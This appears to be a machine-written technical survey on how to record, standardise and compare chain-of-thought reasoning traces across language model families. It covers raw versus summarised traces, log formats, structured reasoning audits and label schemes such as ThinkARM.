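# Standardising and comparing chain-of-thought reasoning traces across language model families

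## Reasoning traces and what a comparison of them would need

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token becomes input for the ones after it, so early steps can affect the answer. Many current models write long traces, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens for one problem. Their developers mark, word, shorten and hide traces in different ways, so researchers need a common basis for comparing traces from different models, or from one model before and after an update.

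### From worked examples to trained reasoning

The usual name for such text is chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used it for a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the output. Their method involved no training. For most of their arithmetic tests, they put eight worked examples before the question, each with its steps written out. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the steps say that the cans hold 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. In their illustration, the model got a similar question about apples wrong when the example gave only the answer, but wrote out steps and got it right when the example included them. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters; smaller ones wrote fluent chains that made no sense. When models wrote a row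 of dots instead of the steps, they did about as well as with no steps, so extra tokens alone did not explain the benefit. A few months later Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, raised accuracy without worked examples by adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer.

Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged. In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to use a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning samples many attempts and adjusts the model towards those that earn a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. A reasoning model is a language model trained in this way to write an extended chain of thought before its final answer.

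The Chinese company DeepSeek published a fuller recipe in January 2025, which partly explains why traces look as they do. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that was rewarded for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between opening and closing "think" tags. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Responses still grew longer, accuracy on the 2024 AIME (an American mathematics competition) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. The traces were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, the company therefore started from thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. R1's traces have their tone and single language because the developer wanted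 them to be readable.

Models also differ before any of this training starts. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 30%. Qwen's output contained explicit checks and changes of approach from the outset, while Llama's contained hardly any. Llama caught up when the researchers trained it on example traces with these habits before the reinforcement learning, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. It also caught up after further training on mathematical web text filtered for the same habits, so a family's style may come partly from the text its base model learned from.

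Reasoning models' responses differ from those of ordinary models in more than length. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) sorts the passages of a trace by function and reports that models without reasoning training spend most of their response carrying out a solution, while reasoning models loop between exploring and checking.

### Raw, summarised and withheld

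Mechanically, a trace is ordinary text with markers around it. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has released publicly. The model outputs a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, writes its reasoning there, and then outputs markers that open a "final" channel for the answer. Software splits the text at these markers.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has the raw trace, as the model generated it. When a model runs only on its provider's servers, the provider decides whether to send the raw trace, a summarised trace (a shortened rewriting), or nothing. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, OpenAI does not expose the raw tokens and sends a summary only on request. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought, a different model writes the summary, and recent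 Claude versions leave the summary field empty by default. OpenAI reports the number of hidden tokens with each response, so outside researchers can compare the lengths of traces they cannot read.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) sort what an observer may have access to into tiers: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed trace, and an explanation written for the user. They warn that a summary may drop hedges, reversals and self-corrections, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They have not tested this, since their experiments cover only internal computation and raw traces. But it is a worrying possibility for comparisons, because many studies count reversals and self-corrections.

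What a provider shows can also change within a model family, meaning models that share a developer and a line of base models. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers several Claude models, and its *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking while Claude 4 models return summaries. Each of these models is a version, one fixed set of weights within the family. The name on the interface does not reliably identify the version, because a provider may put new weights behind an old name.

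### Three meanings of "standardising"

To standardise traces can mean to agree on a record format, on a label set or on a measurement procedure.

A record format specifies the fields in which a researcher stores a trace and the facts about its generation, such as the model, the date and the settings. OpenRouter, for example, passes requests on to many providers. According to its *Reasoning Tokens*, it returns their reasoning in one common field, though some models, including OpenAI's o-series, supply none. One program can then read all the reasoning returned, but the field may hold a raw trace in one record and a provider's summary in the next, and the shared format does not make the two comparable.

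An analyst cuts a trace into segments and assigns them categories from a list called a label set. Gandhi and colleagues used four labels: verification, backtracking (dropping an approach that has failed), subgoal setting, and backward chaining (working from the goal towards the given facts). *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training models with written feedback, uses six, including the same four with very similar definitions. The two sets of figures are still not directly comparable, because Gandhi and colleagues report the average number of times a behaviour occurs per output, whereas *Critique-GRPO* counts each behaviour at most once per response, so a trace with five checks adds five to the first count but only one to the second.

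A measurement procedure specifies the questions, the settings, the number of samples per question, the statistic, and how to allow for chance variation. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) applied one set of seven labels to 44,662 traces from twelve models on eight benchmarks. They gave every model the same limit on total length, but their reasoning settings differed. They requested high effort from Grok-3-Mini, set token limits for the Qwen3 and Claude models, and omitted the setting for the DeepSeek and Kimi models. They also describe the text from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as raw, although Anthropic and AWS say the interface returns summaries for that generation. A difference in label counts between Claude and DeepSeek could therefore come from the models, the settings or the summariser.

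Equal settings are hard to arrange because effort levels such as "high" have no shared definition across model families. OpenAI's guide lists levels from "none" to "xhigh" and says that both the permitted levels and the default depend on the model. In gpt-oss, as Ronacher points out, the level is just a line in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's question, and training determines what the model does with it.

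Two teams that follow the same procedure, with the same questions, models and settings, could still disagree about how to label the traces, such as whether a sentence beginning "wait" is a check or a change of approach.

### One sum, two traces

An invented example makes the choice of measure concrete. A school play sells 14 adult tickets at £12 and 9 child tickets at £7, and the hall costs £50 to hire. How much money is left? One model writes a terse trace:

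```
Adults: 14 × 12 = 168
Children: 9 × 7 = 63
Total: 168 + 63 = 231
Less hire: 231 − 50 = 181
```

Another model takes longer:

```
23 tickets at £12 is 276.
Wait, the children pay £7, not £12.
So adults: 14 × 12 = 168.
Children: 9 × 7 = 63.
Together that is 231.
Take off the hire: 231 − 50 = 181.
Let me check: 181 + 50 = 231, and 231 − 63 = 168.
Good, so 181.
```

| Measure | Terse trace | Longer trace |
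|---|---|---|
| Items separated by spaces | 25 | 56 |
| Words made of letters | 5 | 24 |
| Explicit checks | 0 | 1 |
| Steps in the graph, one per line | 4 | 8 |
| Steps whose numbers enter the answer | 4 | 4 |

The longer trace has either a little over twice or nearly five times as many words as the terse one, depending on whether numerals and signs count as words. Only one model checks its work, and the number of checks also depends on how the annotator counts them. An annotator who treats "Wait, the children pay £7" as both a check and a change of approach will find two checks instead of one.

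A graph of steps has a node for each step and an arrow from each result to the steps that use it. In the terse trace, arrows run from 168 and 63 to 231, and from 231 to 181. The graph of the longer trace contains the same four nodes and three arrows, plus nodes for the dead end at 276, the correction, the check and the restated answer. It has twice as many nodes as the first graph, but the two are identical if the analyst keeps only the steps whose numbers enter the answer. All of these descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on what the comparison is for.

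The similarity of real traces also depends on the measure. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, gave six models the same problems in seven languages and compared each model's traces across languages when both answers were correct. Similarity was 0.770 to 0.857 for whole responses and 0.502 to 0.629 for the contents of individual steps, while agreement on the order of steps was 0.307 to 0.470. Because these scores are on different scales, the ranking of trace pairs is better evidence. Of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-response similarity, between 52.1% and 67.3% fell outside the top quarter for step content, compared with the 75% expected if the two measures were unrelated. The measures also disagreed on English traces for paraphrases of the same question, so translation is not the whole cause.

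The measures also differ in how well they separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. Lee and colleagues scored each one on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Trace length scored 0.507, a count of the word "wait" 0.600, and a small model that read the sequence of labels 0.701.

### What a comparison may have to support

The most modest conclusion to draw from a comparison is that two models write differently. This requires a common measurement procedure and a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to show how much difference chance alone produces. It doesn't require any assumptions about what goes on inside either model. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on labels and characteristic phrases, and it identified the correct source for 79.9% of traces, compared with 8.3% for guessing among twelve models. This is good evidence that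 the text users receive differs between models, although the unequal settings and the Claude summaries may have made the task easier.

To conclude that two models reason differently, a researcher also needs evidence about faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reports what produced the answer. The model behind the terse trace above may have made the same false start without writing it down. Gandhi and colleagues saw something similar during training. Qwen at first wrote out verdicts such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later tried one candidate after another until it hit the target, without writing any evaluations. A count of written checks would fall sharply, though the model was still testing candidates. Wei and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that how to fully account for the computation behind an answer remained an open question, and Sun and colleagues limit their claims to the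 written text for the same reason.

A third use of traces is to infer behavioural drift, a change in a model's behaviour between two versions or dates. This use depends on monitorability, the degree to which a reader of the trace can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa, and one of their case studies shows how easily a test can overstate how informative the trace is. A monitor correctly distinguished cases in which a misleading hint had changed the model's answer from those in which it had not, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

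A visible difference between traces does not imply a difference in monitorability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares DiffusionGemma with the corresponding Gemma model on the same tests. The two models were about equally monitorable, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter traces on every test.

This last conclusion does not strictly depend on the claim about reasoning, because a trace could be a useful sign of drift without being a faithful report. It still needs the most evidence, because the researcher has to measure the behaviour in both versions separately from the traces, then show on known cases that the traces change when the behaviour changes and not otherwise. A provider could change every visible trace without changing the behaviour by replacing only the model that writes its summaries.

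## Formats for recording traces from different models

A researcher can rule out a change of summariser only if each trace is stored with details of how it was generated. The available formats were developed for other purposes, such as pooling datasets, running chat software and monitoring servers, and each omits some information needed to compare models.

### ThoughtSource, from before reasoning models

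*ThoughtSource* (Ott, Hebenstreit and colleagues, 2023) brought fifteen question-answering datasets into one format. Seven cover science or medicine, three cover general knowledge and five consist of mathematical word problems. Together they contain about 352,000 questions, some of which appear in more than one dataset.

The explanations in EntailmentBank were trees of facts and intermediate conclusions, those in ASDiv were nested arithmetic expressions, and those in GSM8K were free-text solutions written by crowd workers. The team gave each dataset a source schema, a list of fields close to the original, and wrote converters that mapped all the datasets into a single standard schema. The converters used rules to turn trees and expressions into sentences, and tidied capitalisation and punctuation. This makes the standard version easier to work with, but some of its wording comes from the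 converters. Anyone comparing the style of ASDiv and GSM8K solutions in the standard version would partly be comparing a program's wording with that of crowd workers, and would need the source versions to notice.

In the standard schema, each question has a type, any answer options, background text, a reference explanation, a correct answer and a list of generated chains of thought. Each generated chain has the full prompt, the service, the model, the author and the date. It also has a list of extracted answers, each marked true or false, and a list of annotations, each with a label, a value, an author and a date. Several annotators can therefore label the same chain without overwriting each other's work.

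Ott and colleagues also generated a collection suited to comparing models, in which every model received the same questions and prompts. They took 33 questions from each of six datasets and ran ten prompts on six models, including GPT-4, Flan-T5-XXL and a model from Cohere, which produced 60 chains per question and 11,880 in total.

The paper's example record, from January 2023, shows the assumptions behind the format. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had to pick a feature that sperm cells have and egg cells lack. The researchers first prompted it to think step by step, with a limit of 512 tokens. They then sent a second prompt that repeated the resulting text and added "Therefore, among A through D, the answer is", and the model answered B. The two prompts separated the reasoning from the answer, whereas a reasoning model marks that boundary itself.

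The schema has no field for why the trace ended, how many tokens it took, whether a provider had rewritten it, or any search or calculation that the model ran partway through. These gaps mattered little for a paragraph of reasoning that the researcher had requested and could read in full, but they are a much bigger problem for a 30,000-token trace from a model whose provider may show only a summary.

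### How current models mark and deliver traces

Other open-weight models use think tags like those of DeepSeek-R1, but the tags do not always appear in the text that the model generates. Ronacher describes DwarfStar, a program for running DeepSeek models that supplies the opening tag when the user turns reasoning on and the closing tag when the user turns it off. With reasoning on, the model's output contains only a closing tag, so a parser that looks for a matching pair would not find the reasoning trace.

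The analysis and final channels of gpt-oss belong to a format that OpenAI calls Harmony. According to OpenAI's guide, the output consists of messages, each with a header that gives its role and, for text from the model, its channel. A third channel, commentary, carries calls to developer-defined tools, such as a weather service, and occasional notes telling the user what the model is about to do. One response may contain several analysis messages with tool calls between them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on this format and warns that the models do not work correctly without it.

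The guide also tells developers to remove the model's earlier reasoning, stored as analysis messages, after it gives a final answer and before they send the next question. They should keep these messages only while the model is still working through tool calls. vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, has a function that does this throughout long conversations. A conversation saved after ten questions may therefore contain ten answers and little or no reasoning, so researchers have to save each trace as the model generates it.

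Providers that run their own models usually deliver traces as labelled objects, so users don't have to parse markers. Anthropic's interface returns a list of blocks, with a thinking block before the answer text, and Google's Gemini interface flags some parts of a response as thoughts. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that a reasoning item in the Responses interface has one list for the summary and, since the release of gpt-oss, a separate list for the raw text.

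Many other companies offer access to models through copies of OpenAI's interfaces. One of these interfaces, Chat Completions, has no official specification for reasoning. OpenAI asks developers who build their own version to follow the gateway OpenRouter and return the raw reasoning text in a field named "reasoning". This OpenRouter convention is the closest thing to a common field.

### One trace from two native formats

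An example from OpenAI's Harmony guide shows what conversion involves. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", the model writes "User asks: 'What is 2 + 2?' Simple arithmetic. Provide answer." in the analysis channel and "2 + 2 = 4." in its final message. A second model might write the same reasoning between think tags and the same answer after the closing tag.

| Field in the common record | From the Harmony output | From the think-tag output |
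|---|---|---|
| Question | User message | User message |
| Trace | Text of the analysis message | Text before the closing tag |
| Answer | Text of the final message | Text after the closing tag |
| Raw or summarised | Raw | Raw, if the researcher ran the model |
| Effort | Line in the system message; medium if absent | Absent from the output; copy it from the request |
| Reason for stopping | Marker for a finished response | End marker, or a report from the software |
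| Model version and date | Absent from the output; add them by hand | Absent from the output; add them by hand |

The trace and answer fields of the two records match, but responses that involve tools are harder to convert. Volcengine's *ChatML vs Harmony*, a post on a Chinese developer site, shows a weather query in both formats. Before the lookup, the user sees the sentence "I'll check the current weather in Tokyo for you." Harmony puts this sentence in the commentary channel, so a converter that copies only the analysis and final channels drops it. The think-tag version puts it after the closing tag, so a converter would store it as part of the answer. The think-tag model would then have a longer recorded answer than the Harmony model, even though both behaved the same way. A converter that joins several analysis messages into one string also loses the points where the model stopped to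 use a tool.

Token counts need similar care. OpenAI's guide prints the output for the sum as 36 token IDs. Eighteen encode the words of the trace, eight encode the answer, and ten are markers and headers. Recording the response's total as the trace length would therefore double it. The second model's count could also differ, because each family divides text into tokens differently.

Experiments that feed a trace back to the model need its opening and closing markers as well as its words. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces from gpt-oss, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 after each sentence and made the model answer at that point, which required rebuilding the input with each family's own markers. A record should therefore identify the template that added the markers, as well as include the trace's text.

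### Telemetry conventions

Companies that build on language models log their requests, and these logs could supply many traces. OpenTelemetry, an open project, sets common names for the measurements that software reports about its own operation. According to Greptime (2026), OpenTelemetry's generative AI group began in April 2024 with basics such as the model's name, token use and delay. Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced the separate event for each message with three fields, for system instructions, input messages and output messages.

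OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes several details that ThoughtSource lacks. It has separate fields for the model the user requested (e.g. "gpt-4") and the model that responded (e.g. "gpt-4-0613"). It also has fields for temperature, random seed, token limit, token counts and the reason the model stopped. It does not list a field for reasoning effort.

The reasoning text itself is recorded in much less detail. In OpenTelemetry's Python code, a reasoning part consists of a string and the label "reasoning", so a raw DeepSeek trace and a summary from Anthropic would look the same in the log. The code records message content only if the user turns this on, and the conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data. The conventions also allow logging software to shorten messages, so a logged trace may stop early even though the model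 finished it.

In the forum post *Guidance Needed on Reasoning Models Integration for Phoenix*, a user of Phoenix, a tool for inspecting such logs, reports a bigger gap in another convention, OpenInference, which the user says has no field for reasoning text. The user also reports that Phoenix left this text out of its formatted view. To work around this, the user split each response into two assistant messages and named one of them "reasoning", so the logs contain twice as many assistant messages as the model sent.

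OpenTelemetry's conventions are the strongest candidate for a general standard, because they belong to no single model developer and others have begun to build on them. An OpenTelemetry package from Microsoft follows the message format, as does *Common\OtelMessageSerializer.cs*, a file in the source code of Microsoft's .NET platform. But OpenTelemetry still marks the generative-AI fields as "Development", and its *Moved* now directs readers to a separate repository for the current text. Software that adopted version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep its old layout unless the user opts in to the new one, so two systems can both follow OpenTelemetry and still produce different records.

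Think tags and Harmony have spread with the models that use them, and OpenAI recommends OpenRouter's field, but none of the three is a settled standard for reasoning text.

### Typed records of an argument

All of these formats store a trace as text, but in *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose storing the argument that the trace contains. The name stands for Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence, and the capitals distinguish their record from an ordinary trace.

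A TRACE record has fields for a claim, its type, the kind of reasoning it calls for, the premises, evidence, objections and verdict. Causal claims have extra fields, including one for whether the available evidence could establish the effect. For the school-play sum in the previous section, a record might have "£181 is left" as the claim, "factual" as its type, "deductive" as the kind of reasoning, and the ticket prices and hire charge as premises. The longer trace's false start at £276 would appear only if the record's writer chose to include it, perhaps as an objection that the model had answered.

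A service checks each document against a stated version of the schema and rejects it if it does not fit. It stores valid documents permanently, as in a database log, and saves any correction as a new revision linked to the old one. New versions of the schema may add or retire fields but may not silently change them, and every program that reads records must declare which versions it accepts. ThoughtSource shows why this is useful, because its table of fields lists "templates_version" but its example record has "fragments_version". A program written for one name would fail on the other.

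Chang and Chang add a rule for AI agents, systems that act as well as answer. An agent may not make a lasting change of state, such as saving a memory, approving a plan or updating an obligation, until a record with a verdict exists. In their flood rescue example, a predictive model predicts with high confidence that a plan will succeed, although its own scores show that the prediction has little support. The record marks the decision as deferred and specifies that a drone observation is needed. Afterwards, the writer adds a revision to the record, and the system approves a different branch of the plan. If a record is missing or unreadable, the program that depends on it must not act. A favourable verdict does not oblige that program to act, because it applies its own policy to the record's contents.

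The rescue is a worked example, and Chang and Chang leave experimental evaluation to future work. The systems they name as using the schema are Edward Chang's own, so there is no sign yet that others have adopted it.

The main difficulty in comparing model families is the writer, the process that turns a trace into a record. Any process that produces a valid document can be the writer, including a single request to a language model. The check at storage concerns the document's form, so two writers could produce different records from the same trace and both would pass. Chang and Chang discuss the related objection that they call language models unreliable reasoners, yet use them for part of the writing in their own reference procedure. They reply that typed fields turn each output into something others can check, and that researchers must measure how reliable the writing is. Until they do,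 a comparison would have to use the same writer for every model and keep the original trace with the record.

### Models trained to write in a fixed form

Another option is to make the model write its trace in an analysable form from the start. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model whose steps look like lines of Python. Each step has a name from a short list for the task, followed by its inputs and outputs. No computer runs the steps; the model writes the outputs itself. In roughly this style, the school-play sum could read:

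```
subtotal("adult", 14, 12) -> 168
subtotal("child", 9, 7) -> 63
add(168, 63) -> 231
subtract(231, 50) -> 181
```

A short program can then check the trace, for example by testing whether it has one "subtotal" step for each kind of ticket. Leng and colleagues call such a check an audit.

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on example traces that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 had written in this format, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and keeping to the format. Their main test was a set of medical calculations based on patients' notes. Some questions give the model a formula, and others give it a list of rules whose points it has to add up.

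| Audit | Traces that failed it | Accuracy when failed | Accuracy when passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: one evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules: correct sum of all rule outputs | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas: correct arithmetic | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

On the rule questions, traces that skipped rules or contained wrong sums had wrong answers much more often. Difficulty may explain part of this, since a question with many rules gives a model more chances to skip one and to make other mistakes. On the formula questions, half the traces failed the arithmetic audit, but their final answers were no less accurate. The audit required exact equality, while the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance, so the audit could flag discrepancies that did not affect whether an answer was marked correct.

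Leng and colleagues also tried audits that did not have to be written by hand. They reduced each trace to its sequence of step names, fitted simple statistical models to these sequences, and compared accuracy between the least and most typical thirds of the traces. With one of these statistical models, accuracy on the formula questions was 72% for the least typical third and 97% for the most typical.

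Only one of the two kinds of audit gave similar results on another model. The researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to write in the same format and repeated the tests. On the rule questions, traces with one evaluation step per rule were right 43% of the time and the others 18%, much as before. But typical traces now did worse than unusual ones, at 32% against 46%, although this difference was not statistically significant. These results cover only one pair of models, but they give some reason to prefer explicit checks to typicality when comparing families, since typical traces may be more accurate than unusual ones in one model and less accurate in another.

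A serious objection to all of this is that imposing a format changes what is being measured. Leng and colleagues' results partly support this. They also trained the same base model on ordinary prose reasoning, and the overall averages were almost equal, at 59.9% for the structured version and 59.1% for the prose version. But the structured version scored higher on the medical formulas (83.6% against 75.9%) and lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (34.3% against 38.4%). The format may not be the only cause of these differences, because the two versions also learned from example solutions with different authors.

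Retraining models to write traces in the same form seems to defeat the purpose of comparing existing models. A retrained Qwen model and a retrained Llama model would have comparable traces, but they would no longer be the models whose habits the researcher wanted to compare. Retraining would also obscure any differences made by a provider's update. Prompting avoids retraining, but the added instruction may change the response. With a hosted reasoning model, prompting would also shape only the visible answer, while the raw trace stayed hidden. Converting traces after generation leaves the model unchanged, and the researcher can repeat the conversion if the first attempt loses information.

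### The minimum record for a comparison

Comparing traces across model families requires the unedited output, including its markers, and seven facts about that output. Typed arguments and Python-like steps are not necessary.

| Field | What to store | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The name requested, the name returned and, for open weights, the exact release | Versions in one family can behave very differently |
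| Date | The time of the request | New weights may appear under an old name |
| Settings | Effort, temperature, token limit and any random seed | A difference in settings can look like a difference between models |
| Prompt | The full text that the model received, including the template | Software may add instructions that the researcher did not write |
| Raw or summarised | The status of the text and, if known, the source of the summary | A summary reflects a second model's choices |
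| Truncation | Why the model stopped, and any later cut by logging software | An incomplete trace may lack its final checks |
| Token count | Separate counts for trace and answer | The count gives the length of a trace that the provider hides |

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) shows how much the model version can matter. Affonso had 25 models play classic strategy games and measured how often they cooperated when they could gain by betraying the other player. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. A dataset that labelled all their traces "OpenAI" would group together three models that behave quite differently.

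For hosted models, the name the provider returns is better evidence of which model produced a trace than the name requested, but the provider can change the weights and keep the same name. The date is then the only field that can separate the old traces from the new ones. Researchers who plan to study updates have to start collecting traces before the update, because they can't sample a hosted model after the provider withdraws it.

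Recording the full prompt matters most when the software applies a setting by adding text to the prompt. At maximum effort, DwarfStar adds a paragraph to a DeepSeek model's system prompt. Ronacher shows that this paragraph instructs the model to be very thorough and to test its logic against edge cases. A researcher who stored only the question and counted the checks in the trace might attribute them to a habit of the DeepSeek family, without knowing that the prompt included an instruction to check.

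Truncation has a similar effect on counts. Checks often come near the end of a trace, as in the longer school-play example, so a token limit can remove them from a verbose model's traces without affecting a terse model's. The recorded stop reason shows whether a trace hit the token limit or ended on its own, but not whether the logging software cut it afterwards.

The token count also helps check the raw-or-summarised field. If a provider reports 5,000 reasoning tokens but returns only 300 tokens of text, that text cannot be the complete raw trace, whatever the provider calls the field containing it.

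## Studies that label traces with categories fixed in advance

To compare thousands of traces, an analyst has to turn the text into something countable. One approach is to take a set of labels from an established theory of how people solve problems or argue, and have a language model, called the annotator model, assign them. Because the labels do not depend on the traces, researchers can apply them to any model family.

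### ThinkARM's eight episodes

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* presents ThinkARM, a method of this kind. Its categories come from Alan Schoenfeld, who analysed hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians thinking aloud as they worked on problems. He divided their work into stretches with different functions, called episodes, and eventually identified seven types of episode. The ThinkARM team added an eighth, for giving the final answer, because developers train models to finish with an answer in a set form.

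The team gave 15 models 100 olympiad-level maths problems on a range of topics. The 1,500 responses contained 410,991 sentences. To choose an annotator model, the team labelled all the responses to nine of the problems by hand (7,067 sentences) and compared four models' labels with the human ones. Each candidate received a guidebook of definitions and examples, along with the preceding text and its labels, and had to justify every choice. GPT-5 matched the human label for 86.3% of sentences, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 86.1%, and the team used GPT-5 to label the full set.

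Raw agreement can flatter an annotator, because two annotators who both use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

GPT-5's kappa was about 0.83, which implies that about 20% of its labels would have matched the human labels by chance. GPT-5 still disagreed with the human label on roughly one sentence in seven, so a difference of a point or two between models means little.

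The table gives the percentage of tokens in each type of episode. R1-Distill is a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, a process called distillation.

| Episode | Function | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Phi-4-Reasoning | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Takes in the question | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Analyse | Works out the problem's structure | 30.8 | 26.9 | 27.8 | 25.6 | 13.0 |
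| Plan | Commits to a strategy | 5.7 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Implement | Carries the strategy out | 36.4 | 34.4 | 37.5 | 36.9 | 65.8 |
| Explore | Tries tentative ideas | 9.2 | 13.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 1.0 |
| Verify | Judges whether something is right | 10.2 | 11.4 | 8.9 | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| Monitor | Comments on progress or confusion | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Answer | Gives the final answer | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
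| Average tokens | | 9,250 | 9,897 | 9,957 | 12,931 | 2,649 |

The biggest contrast is between Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on cut the share of implementation from 66% to 37% and raised the share of exploration from 1% to 12%.

The reasoning models also went through these episodes in a similar order. The team rescaled every trace to run from 0% to 100% and found three phases. Reading, analysis and planning were most common at the start, implementation peaked in the middle, and verification rose steadily towards the end. Monitoring was common at the start and the end.

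The team concluded that distillation passes on the teacher's profile as well as its answers, since the 1.5-billion-parameter student's shares are close to R1's. But the reasoning models outside the R1 series are at least as close. Measured by the percentage of tokens that would have to change category to turn one profile into the other, the three R1-Distill models differ from R1 by 6% to 7%, Phi-4-Reasoning by 5% and Qwen3-32B by 6%. Distillation does seem to give a small model the general profile of a reasoning model, but these figures don't show that it passes on anything specific to DeepSeek.

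Averages on olympiad problems may also hide real differences between families. R1 and Qwen3-32B used almost the same share of their tokens for verification on these problems (10.2% and 10.5%). But when the team ran both models on 50 school-level word problems from GSM8K, the shares were 8.2% for R1 and 55.9% for Qwen3-32B.

### What the episodes reveal about errors and shortened traces

The ThinkARM team fitted a logistic regression to 500 traces from five open models to see which patterns go with correct answers. The regression estimates the probability of a correct answer from a weighted sum of features, which included the share of each episode and the frequency of each transition between episodes. A high share of exploration had the largest negative weight (−0.54). Moving from exploration to monitoring had the largest positive weight (+0.41), but moving from exploration straight to verification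 had a negative weight (−0.45), perhaps because the model was checking an unfinished idea. Problem difficulty could explain part of these results, since hard problems produce both more exploration and more wrong answers.

Another of the team's experiments is closer to a test of an update, because it compares R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with versions that other researchers had retrained in three ways to make its traces shorter.

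| Version | Average tokens | Reduction | Analyse | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,897 | | 26.9% | 11.4% |
| Arora and Zanette's method | 5,312 | 46% | 28.3% | 9.9% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 59% | 20.8% | 8.4% |
| L1 | 2,437 | 75% | 18.3% | 7.0% |

The team interprets this as evidence that the methods differ in kind, with L1 and ThinkPrune removing loops of analysis and checking that Arora and Zanette's method keeps. The labels clearly show that something other than length changed. However, the share of verification falls as the amount of shortening increases, so the figures would look much the same if all three methods removed checks first and stopped at different points. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing versions shortened by the same amount.

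### Longer and shorter lists

Schoenfeld's theory is about mathematics, and Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, wanted a vocabulary for reasoning of any kind. They drew 28 elements from cognitive science and sorted them into four groups:

- four properties that sound reasoning should keep throughout, such as logical coherence
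- five controls over one's own thinking, such as choosing a strategy
- seven ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by position in space
- twelve operations, such as verification, abstraction and backtracking

An annotator marked where each element appeared in traces from 18 models that worked with text, images or audio. The paper reports 192,000 traces in its summary but 170,000 in its introduction. For comparison, the researchers collected 54 records of people thinking aloud.

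People used more abstraction, while the models relied more on reasoning forward from the given facts. On open-ended problems, such as dilemmas and diagnoses, the models narrowed to a few rigid strategies, although the successful traces used a wider range. The comparison with people is less certain than the comparisons between models, because the human sample is small and someone talking through a problem may skip things that a model writes down. The link with success has some experimental support, since prompting models to follow the sequence of elements found in successful traces improved performance on open-ended problems by 66.7% in the best case.

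Kargupta and colleagues also reviewed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models. They found that 60% dealt with breaking problems into parts, but only 16% with self-awareness and 8% with working backwards from the goal. A long list of categories makes neglected behaviour visible, but it is harder to apply because the annotator has to distinguish "evaluation" from "verification" and "hierarchical" from "network" organisation.

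*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) uses a much shorter list from education, which ranks mental tasks in six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. The researchers split traces into steps and labelled each step automatically, with people validating the process. In mathematics, the models followed a similar sequence from remembering through understanding and applying to evaluating, which resembles ThinkARM's three phases. On harder problems, they did less applying and more analysing.

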